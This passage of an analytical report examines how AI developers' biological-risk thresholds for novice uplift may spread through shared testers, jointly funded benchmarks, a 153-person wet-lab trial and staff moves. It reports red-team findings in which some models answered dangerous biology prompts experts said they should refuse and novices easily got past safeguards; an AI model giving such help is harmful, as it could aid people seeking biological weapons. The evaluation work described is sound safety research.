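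Two months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* again found that the model outscored every human expert on the four tests. SecureBio's scientists judged that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90 percent for the best models.

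SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, including an ordinary version, one without trained refusals and two with safeguards. Astra scored 57.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest SecureBio had seen, but its 61.6 percent on the test of rare specialist knowledge was below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6 percent. In another test, AI agents had to rebuild published biological AI models from the scientific papers describing them. The Astra version without refusals recovered 83 percent of the original models' performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio's earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave it an average of 82 percent, so the size of the improvement may depend on which tasks and versions are compared.

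### Other testers

Other organisations also test for biological dangers, but fewer of their arrangements are public. SecureBio wrote long virology tasks for Claude Mythos Preview with Deloitte and Signature Science, according to *SecureBio*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's published evaluations of the model. Signature Science also does government work. Turner (2026) recalled in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that during his many years there "the work was for the US government".

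*Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, names SecureBio and Red Queen Bio as specialists that AI companies often use. The only specific Red Queen Bio project in the sources for this report is less clearly a safety test. The vendor site AI CERTs, citing an Axios report, says that GPT-5 improved a harmless laboratory process in work with Red Queen Bio in late 2025.

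Government institutes also test models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the British and American AI safety institutes, now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as developing and running tests related to biological risk. The table below omits them because it lists only work with a named developer.

| Tester | Developer | Model | Year | Kind of test | Source |
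| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Scientific | Anthropic | Models of 2023 | 2023 | Red-teaming | Casagrande |
| Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Published 2024 | Controlled study with 100 people | OpenAI |
| Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Earlier set of 60 questions, run by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Red Queen Bio | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2025 | Harmless laboratory process | AI CERTs |
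| SecureBio | xAI | Not specified | By December 2025 | Benchmark used to measure refusals | METR |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Long virology tasks | *SecureBio* |
| SecureBio | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Pre-release assessment | SecureBio |
| SecureBio | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Pre-release assessment and later safeguard test | SecureBio |
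| SecureBio | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Pre-release assessment | OpenAI |

### How a shared tester could carry a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised to act when its model significantly helps novices, and hires a tester to find out whether it does. The tester already has a set of virology questions and the scores of experts who have answered them, and the developer chooses a level within the range of those scores as its warning sign. A second developer licenses the same questions, gets the same expert scores and chooses a similar level. The two companies may have worded their thresholds differently, but they now look for the same evidence that a model has crossed them. When they next revise their policies, they may describe the threshold in terms of what they have been measuring.

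The evidence is strongest for the first step, the shared test questions, because five developers have cited SecureBio's benchmarks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the Virology Capabilities Test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

The Virology Capabilities Test comes with expert scores as well as questions. The 36 experts scored 22.1 percent on average, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounded the latter up to 31 percent, as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the warning level for its novice threshold. Another company could use the same data and choose the much lower average instead. If companies chose the same level, that would be good evidence of a common source.

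Companies that use the same questions and the same warning level can still disagree about whether a model exceeds it, because they score refusals differently. Suppose a model answers 160 of the test's 322 questions correctly, gets 122 wrong and refuses 40. If refusals count as failures, it scores 50 percent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which gives 57 percent, and OpenAI's cautious method counts them as successes, which gives 62 percent. Only OpenAI's method would put the model above a warning level of 60 percent.

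These tests compare a model with experts, although the threshold is about novices. OpenAI reasons that novices lack practical laboratory knowledge, and that a model that can troubleshoot as well as a specialist might supply it. Developers that use the same tests may come to share this assumption without writing it into their thresholds.

Testers could also pass on a view of who counts as a novice. The best hint of this is that Casagrande, in his Senate statement, distinguished experienced scientists, people with less training and people with low skill, and twelve days later OpenAI's first framework graded risk along similar lines. Gryphon was working with several developers by then, and its study with OpenAI came out the following month. But these are natural categories, and OpenAI may have chosen its grades before it spoke to Gryphon.

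Researchers who study terrorism could have supplied the same idea. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should account for low-skill attackers because they are more likely to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm. They cite a 2023 article on terrorism co-written by Ackerman. They also criticize existing benchmarks for seeming to focus on sophisticated threats, so in their view tests did not yet match companies' policies, which address novices.

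### When the client shapes the test

A developer usually decides what it wants to know before it hires a tester, so the threshold may shape the test. OpenAI presented its GPT-4 study as a way to put its new framework into practice. The students in the study had to have taken at least one university biology course, which matches the framework's example of basic training. This suggests that OpenAI chose participants to fit its threshold, though the participant requirements and the threshold could have developed together.

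Testers have also reached conclusions that did not match their clients' focus on novices. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio judged that the model's refusals to give practical details probably limited how much it could help novices. SecureBio was more concerned that the model could help experts plan. A tester's report may influence how strictly a company tests, but OpenAI's high threshold was still about novices in September 2026.

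Confidentiality limits what testers can pass from one developer to another. OpenAI has not published the 60 questions it wrote with Gryphon, partly so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Everyone who took part in the GPT-4 study signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ackerman and colleagues wrote that non-disclosure and security concerns prevented them from describing their earlier experiments or saying who they were for. However, consultants remember what one client's study found and may use it to advise the next client without revealing any details.

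Developers could also share results themselves. In 2023 Anthropic said it was briefing governments and other AI companies on the details of its red-teaming, so a company could have learned of Gryphon's findings without hiring Gryphon.

SecureBio's main virology benchmark dates from 2025, too late to have influenced the first novice thresholds. It could have affected how companies applied their thresholds, or later revisions such as OpenAI's of April 2025. Gryphon started early enough to affect the first wordings, but its only known developer clients were OpenAI and Anthropic, which initially left novices out of their thresholds.

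### Who pays and what testers may publish

Developers have paid for much of the testing they rely on. Casagrande welcomed that companies had "engaged us", and a firm that depends on such work has some reason to avoid upsetting its clients. SecureBio has a wider range of funders. According to Mueller and Donoughe, it has a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Forum, licence income from developers, a research contract with CAISI and a share of a contract with the EU's AI Office. As a non-profit, it cannot sell a stake to a developer. But the companies whose models it tests support it both as customers and through the Forum, their industry body, and Mueller and Donoughe do not say how much of its income comes from each source.

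SecureBio also has several roles that could conflict. If a developer uses SecureBio's lists to remove dangerous material from training data and then hires SecureBio to test the model, SecureBio is partly testing its own work. Its staff briefed CAISI officials who were working on biological standards, and two of its researchers co-wrote McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, which covers tests like SecureBio's. These links may reflect a shortage of people with the right knowledge, but through them one organisation's assumptions can reach companies, governments and the standards for judging both.

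SecureBio said that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, but that SecureBio kept control of the methods. It followed AI Evaluator Forum guidelines on transparency in independent assessments and published a full report. The report included an unflattering figure on refusals, which is good evidence that SecureBio could publish results a client might not like. However, the refusal test took place after the model's limited release, so it could not have affected the decision to begin that release.

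SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) says that under voluntary testing, access varies between developers, companies often set the scope, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. It proposes that the US government require independent biological tests for any model the government buys or uses, and protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and deal with the risks it finds. SecureBio would probably gain business from such a rule, but its criticism of the current arrangements does not depend on that.

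It also doubted that dangerous biological ability would appear as "a single, clear line", and expected a spectrum of uplift instead. If so, testers can report where a model falls on it, but someone else has to decide where to set the threshold. Physical experiments would help, but Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, called them "costly and slow" in the Financial Times article. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, added that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon.

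## Tests and trials that developers funded jointly

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared the cost of experiments that would be too slow and expensive for one company to run alone, partly through the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The Forum says the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. Amazon and Meta are not on the fund's list of supporters. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing down. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own industry body now manages grants for tests of their products.

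Two of the fund's grants paid for sets of test questions about dangerous biology. The Forum also helped pay for the largest public wet-lab trial so far to test whether AI models help novices.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test use original photographs and microscope images as well as text. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used the test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

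This format helps explain why the virologists averaged only 22.1 percent. An expert who judges any single statement correctly three times out of four would get all five statements in a question right only about 24 percent of the time. An expert can therefore score low while being right about most of the individual statements.

The best model in the original test beat 94 percent of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. The Frontier Model Forum has made the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

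### The bacterial benchmark

The fund also paid Nemesys Insights, a research company, to build a benchmark on bacterial weapons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from the web, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. The team then removed duplicates and kept prompts that were hard to answer with an ordinary search engine, for instance because the search gave a wrong answer or would have taken hours. This left 1,010 prompts about nine parts of an attack, including non-scientific parts such as avoiding detection.

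The team chose prompts that a search engine cannot answer, so web search serves as the benchmark's baseline. The team counts a good answer from a model as a sign of uplift. But no novice takes part, so the results cannot show whether a beginner would think to ask the question or could act on the reply.

The prompts are open-ended and have no answer key, so developers cannot train a model on the answers, even by accident, but experts have to judge every reply. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested the prompts on one openly available model. It refused 8.1 percent of them, though the researchers had expected a safe model to refuse most, even when testers tried to get round its safeguards. They withheld the model's name because it refused so few requests that naming it might help an attacker. Fifteen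 experts then rated 942 answers on several scales.

| Rating by experts | Average, out of 10 | Answers rated 6 or higher | Answers rated 8 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger to the public | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | Not given | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The answers were usually accurate but often too incomplete to act on. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ or A-, depending on how cautious the assessor wanted to be.

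That grade depends heavily on how the team combined the ratings. If an answer must be accurate, complete and dangerous to count, the model earns an A. If an answer counts when it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, 47.6 percent of answers count and the model earns a C. The 47.6 percent is also doubtful, because the paper gives a figure between 75.9 and 94.4 percent on the same measure for each of the nine parts of an attack, and an overall percentage cannot be lower than every one of its parts.

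Developers that use the bacterial benchmark are harder to find than those that use the virology test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes the closest example, a test that Nemesys Insights ran for Amazon. Nemesys gave Amazon's model 120 prompts, but it is unclear whether any came from the benchmark. The model answered 78 of the 120 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's biological threshold. Like SecureBio, Nemesys has both built a jointly funded test and advised a single developer on whether its model was dangerous.

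### A wet-lab trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the wet-lab trial that the Forum and Sentinel Bio had announced in June 2025. Its funding statement lists grants from the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which also supports the AI Safety Fund. The trial's design also matches the announcement, except that the Forum had described a single AI model and the participants could use models from three developers.

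Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one senior author was at METR. The team recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, then assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use search engines, videos and other online resources, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The 77 in the other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous biological requests.

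The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence and used only harmless materials. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The researchers registered this measure before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group.

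| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

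On the main measure, the group with AI models did slightly worse than the group without, but the difference was one person, which is too small to be meaningful. The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate, and they had greatly overestimated how many people would succeed without help.

The models seemed to help most with cell culture, which the group that had them completed about six days earlier than the group that did not. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. That result is weak evidence on its own, because Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks.

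Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. It suggested that a novice with AI models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest loss and a large gain. The analysis gave an 85.5 percent probability that the models helped at all.

Participants with models also got further through the work. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. For each task, the estimated probability that the models helped people advance was between 81 and 96 percent. A person who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

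The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in the DNA task, which beginners may not know enough to spot. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, people with models came to think less of them, while people without grew more confident that a model would have helped.

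Hong and colleagues thank staff from all six Forum members for help with the trial's design and operation. They say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum had promised that an independent advisory board would review the results before publication, but the board included representatives of two funders and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. These ties matter because a finding of little uplift suits AI companies. Still, the registered plan and the blind assessment of samples left little room for anyone to influence the main result.

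### What the trial could have missed

The trial's main weakness is that it could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for a success rate of nearly one in five without AI, but the actual rate was about one in 15. They calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result therefore makes a very large uplift unlikely but is quite compatible with a doubling.

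The trial may also have understated how much models could help a determined attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours of laboratory time and could not study at home, whereas Anthropic's framework assumes that an attacker has up to a year. Many made limited use of the models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

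In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks. Each task was a separate exercise, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. Passing all of them would not have shown that a participant could make a virus from start to finish.

The trial is the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, but its models are also out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks and were more than a year old by late October 2026. No laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026 appears to have been published by then. Earlier public wet-lab studies had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time.

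### A computer-based study with a much larger effect

Eight days after the wet-lab results, Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI reported a far larger effect on written and coding tasks. In their study, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

The study used eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people with no scientific background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

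On four of the tests, the team could compare novices with experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI models beat the experts on three. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices were supposed to have ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The participants evidently did not get the best answers the models could give, perhaps because they overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards.

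The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting AI models, which a typical beginner lacks. All participants knew whether they had access to the models, and a few found the questions from two public tests online. These problems could have shifted the estimate but seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

### Why the results differ

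Both teams used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the difference. But the tasks were very different. A novice answering a written question can copy the model's answer, so the result largely reflects the model's knowledge. In a laboratory, the novice has to use the answer to do careful physical work and notice when that work goes wrong.

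| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Written questions and coding tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Estimated effect of models | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) |

The two factors are also not directly comparable. In the laboratory, 55 percent of the internet group completed the cell culture task, so even a perfect model could have raised success on it by a factor of at most about 1.8. Difficult written tests leave much more room for improvement, because people without help get most questions wrong.

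Zhang and colleagues report a roughly fourfold gain on one test as their most extreme case. Their overall figure of 4.16 is slightly higher, which suggests that it comes from a statistical model, such as one that compares odds, and is not a simple ratio of scores. If accuracy rose from 10 to 30 percent, for example, the score would triple but the odds would rise by a factor of nearly four.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia essay, treats the studies as complementary, suggesting that AI is removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It also points to an untested case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment that trained staff or a robotic laboratory then carry out. The novice's lack of laboratory skill would matter much less in that case, and the computer-based result would be the better guide. The Forum raised a similar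 concern about AI agents and remote laboratories in July 2026.

Whether models had crossed a threshold defined by novice uplift depends largely on what the novice must be able to do. If it is enough for a model to give beginners knowledge and troubleshooting advice that used to require an expert, the computer-based study is strong evidence that models had crossed the threshold by mid-2025. But the wet-lab trial did not show that they had crossed it if the model must enable beginners to produce something in a laboratory. Most of the Forum members' thresholds refer to creating, producing or developing a weapon, so the wet-lab trial is more relevant to them. The computer-based study is more relevant to the Forum's looser description, under which saving an attacker time or expertise can be enough.

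The two studies also show that a model can score well on a benchmark without helping novices much. Models beat nearly all the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but novices using models did worse than the models alone, and novices in a laboratory gained modestly if at all. A developer that relies on the benchmark alone is therefore being cautious, and could restrict a model that gives beginners little practical help. But benchmarks take days, while the trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to report, by which time the companies had released newer models.

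### Shared evidence and separate judgements

Joint funding has probably done more to align how developers test their models than how they word their thresholds. The novice criterion is older than the AI Safety Fund's first grants, and the wet-lab results came nine months after the Forum's brief. The thresholds seem to have shaped the tests more than the tests shaped the thresholds. Companies were worried about people with little training, so the Forum paid for a trial with such people.

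The trial gave the companies a common method. Their staff helped design an experiment that randomly assigned novices to groups, including one that had the internet but no AI. A company whose staff had helped would find it awkward to dismiss a similar trial later just because it disliked the result.

But one trial cannot test a model against every company's baseline. A comparison group without AI suits Google DeepMind's baseline and comes close to OpenAI's, but Meta and Microsoft would have needed a third group with a freely available model. Because so few people finished, adding that group would have required many more participants.

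The companies' different burdens of proof also affect how they could use these results. A company that acts only when a test shows uplift could cite the 5.2 and 6.6 percent and do nothing. Anthropic has to show that a model is well below its threshold, which would be difficult with an interval that reaches 2.62.

Hong and colleagues present their estimate as an empirical starting point for a debate that has relied mostly on theory. Developers could use it to define "significant" more precisely, for example by agreeing whether a factor of 1.4 is enough to require stronger safeguards. That would bring the meaning of their thresholds closer together, even if the wording stayed the same.

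### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The latest joint venture is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced on 24 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, OpenAI has promised £100 million and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million.

Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are contributing in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI will give computing power, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for vetted developers of tools against pandemics. Anthropic will give credits, access and technical support. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they tie part of the lab's work to the companies' models. Google DeepMind will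 join research projects, and the British company Basecamp Research will provide access to its AI models for biology.

The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, so it is mainly a project to use AI for defence. The Hindustan Times reports a second objective, to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The Cabinet Office announcement refers to understanding and preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, but does not mention measuring uplift or setting thresholds. The AI Security Institute, which already tests models, will receive a further £120 million in the same package.

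There is little public laboratory evidence on uplift to experts, and the lab could still add to it if its scientists report how much the models speed up their work. Their reports would be less informative about uplift to novices.

Most of the early praise came from people involved. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the lab "a major new global institution". Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the prime minister on AI, praised the government's foresight. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, sees the lab as part of a British attempt to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring AI, even though Britain lags behind the United States and China in building it.

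Stan notes that the announcement does not name a director, site or start date, or give the period over which the government will spend its £100 million. The lab will have a scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and the third sector. The Cabinet Office has not yet named them or said whether the companies that supply the models will have a say in what the lab studies and publishes.

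## Staff who moved between developers, testers and government

Staff from all six Forum members advised on the wet-lab trial while keeping their jobs. Others have changed employers and taken their knowledge with them. A group of early OpenAI employees left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Since then, researchers and managers have moved among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and between companies, research organisations and government. If hiring spread the novice threshold, a company's wording should have shifted towards that of a new employee's former employer soon after the person arrived. One documented move fits that pattern, but there is a simpler explanation for it.

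### What an employee can take to a new job

People who have worked on a developer's safety policy bring its vocabulary to their next job, where colleagues may pick up a convenient word such as "novice" without much thought. Staff who move also bring a threat model. Someone who has spent two years worrying about untrained loners will probably ask about them in the new job, even if the new team has been thinking about state laboratories. New staff may also have firm views on how much evidence is enough, for example whether a high score on a virology benchmark should trigger safeguards or only further study.

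Staff who change jobs normally cannot share a former employer's private test results, because they have signed confidentiality agreements and US trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps secret. For example, a scientist might run a private trial in which 30 of 100 novices complete a procedure with a model and 28 of 100 complete it without one. If she then joined a competitor, she could not disclose those figures, but she could tell her new colleagues that written tests can overstate how much a model helps beginners, because many people in the field hold that professional opinion. In practice the figures and the opinion are hard to separate, since the private trial may be why she is so confident.

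Companies can also lawfully share information that their employees may not. For example, Anthropic could share its private list of worrying CBRN capabilities through the Forum, but an employee who had read the list could not simply give it to OpenAI.

These restrictions make it difficult to prove that hiring spread a threshold. The best proof would be an unusual, unpublished detail from one company appearing in another's policy, but departing employees are not allowed to share such details. General ideas and published phrases could have reached the new employer without any hire. The evidence below about staff moves is therefore only circumstantial.

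### The documented moves

| Person | Earlier role | New role | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI staff | Founders of Anthropic | Left OpenAI in late 2020; founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of language-model alignment at OpenAI | Founder of the research group whose evaluation team became METR | 2021 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of that research group | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
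| Jan Leike | Co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team | Alignment researcher at Anthropic | May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | Member of technical staff at Anthropic | January 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Member of technical staff at Anthropic | Head of preparedness at OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Chen Bo Calvin Zhang | Researcher at Scale AI | Research programme manager at OpenAI | June 2026 |
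| Steph Guerra | Official at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Head of AI and biology work at RAND | By October 2026 |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser on AI to the British prime minister | Head of international affairs at Anthropic | By October 2026 |

Only Karnofsky is documented as having a job designing a threshold policy. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Anthropic had confirmed he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Scandinaro's job at OpenAI was to lead the team responsible for severe risks. The others worked on something else or for organisations that do not set a developer's thresholds.

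### Did the wording follow the people?

Anthropic's founders cannot have brought a threshold from OpenAI, because neither company had one until 2023. They may have brought a concern about catastrophic risks. According to Fortune (2025), they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. If a shared outlook from their OpenAI years had produced the novice criterion, both companies' first frameworks should have included it. Anthropic left it out in September 2023, and OpenAI included it three months later.

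Christiano also left OpenAI before it had a framework. His influence on Anthropic is the best documented in the table, because Anthropic credited the framework he was developing as a model for its own. He influenced Anthropic's policy from outside the company, through work that he and his colleagues were doing for the whole field. He later joined the US institute when governments were beginning to discuss thresholds, and Anthropic planned to share its private list of capabilities with institutes of that kind. He was therefore well placed to pass ideas in both directions, although no public document shows that he affected the biological wording.

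Leike's is the move that fits the pattern. A senior researcher at OpenAI, he resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety culture had come second to "shiny products", according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. He joined Anthropic the same month. In October, five months after hiring him, Anthropic added people with "basic technical backgrounds" to its threshold. OpenAI already had a similar criterion when he left.

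Anthropic changed its threshold five months after Leike arrived, but little besides the timing suggests that he influenced the change, and it could easily have happened without him. At OpenAI he worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, which has little to do with what a biology student could do with a chatbot. OpenAI's framework had been online since December 2023, so anyone at Anthropic could have read it. Anthropic also named other influences on its revision, including conversations through the Forum.

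The closest match in wording went in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI, and no documented move explains it. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a description of novices almost identical to the one Anthropic had published in October 2024. Nobody in the table moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in those six months. Scandinaro's move to Anthropic came too late to explain the match. Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that he became a product manager at Google DeepMind in September 2022, worked on synthetic data for its Gemini models, and moved to Anthropic in May 2025.

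### A new head of preparedness and an unchanged threshold

Scandinaro's hiring is a better test of whether a senior newcomer changes a threshold. He had worked for all three companies that published the first frameworks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the appointment on 3 February 2026 and said he would work closely with Scandinaro on changes needed across the whole company (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

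Almost seven months after hiring a head of preparedness from Anthropic, OpenAI had not moved its published biological threshold any closer to Anthropic's. In May OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still judged its newest model under the framework announced in April 2025.

One reason may be that no single person controls the text. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the framework. Scandinaro also had little time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded his team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, and says that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and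 for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Adnkronos reported that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself.

The team had already lost its first leader, Aleksander Madry. He came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and led the team when OpenAI announced it in 2023, but OpenAI later moved him to work on AI reasoning. The novice criterion stayed in place through both reorganisations, which suggests that once a company has published a first version, its later wording depends more on that version than on who is in charge.

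In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of the document dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The immediate reason for the rewrite was cybersecurity, so the biological threshold may stay as it is. If it does move closer to Anthropic's, one possible reason would be Scandinaro's nine months at Anthropic, but OpenAI could also have read Anthropic's current published policy.

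Karnofsky's case cannot be tested in the same way, because his previous employers were not AI developers with their own thresholds. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, before OpenAI had a framework. At Carnegie he studied early warnings from capability tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes his work there as an account of the principles behind commitments "such as the Responsible Scaling Policy". So the policy influenced his writing before he was paid to work on it. Anthropic's novice criterion was also three months old when he joined the company.

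### Biologists and people who study uplift

People who know about weapons or measure uplift are the most likely to affect a biological threshold when they change jobs, but most of the well-documented moves involve founders, executives and AI researchers. Companies seldom name the biologists who write or apply their thresholds. When OpenAI disputed the report about its preparedness team, it mentioned a leader for biology and chemistry but did not name them, and Anthropic did not identify the biosecurity experts it consulted in 2023. The most relevant moves could therefore have happened with little public record.

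Guerra is the clearest example of a biosecurity specialist who changed employers. She has a doctorate in cancer research and turned to biosecurity after the COVID-19 pandemic began about six months into her first federal job. She worked at the White House science office and then at NIST, where she expanded the government's ability to test AI models for national security dangers. She now leads a RAND team that advises on the same dangers. RAND (2026) interviewed her on its podcast in October.

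Her account of the risks shows that people can adopt a word before they adopt its definition. She divides the risks into three categories. The first, "bioweapons uplift", covers help that lowers the technical, operational or motivational barriers to getting a weapon. The second is help in getting round biosecurity controls to obtain materials, and the third is the design of biological weapons that do not exist in nature.

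Guerra uses "uplift" more broadly than the companies do. She includes motivation, so a model that persuaded a hesitant person to attempt an attack would count even if it taught that person no biology. None of the thresholds that the Forum collected covers this. Like the companies, she worries about training, and fears that more people will be able to "upskill" to the level needed to make a dangerous virus. But her team's recent report concentrated on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which is far more demanding than the companies' usual threshold of help with a known weapon.

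Companies had published their novice thresholds well before Guerra gave this account, and RAND does not write thresholds for developers. Her move is therefore more relevant to how government and independent researchers test models than to how companies set thresholds. Someone who has built tests for the government can tell a research institute what officials find persuasive, but not the results of classified or confidential tests.

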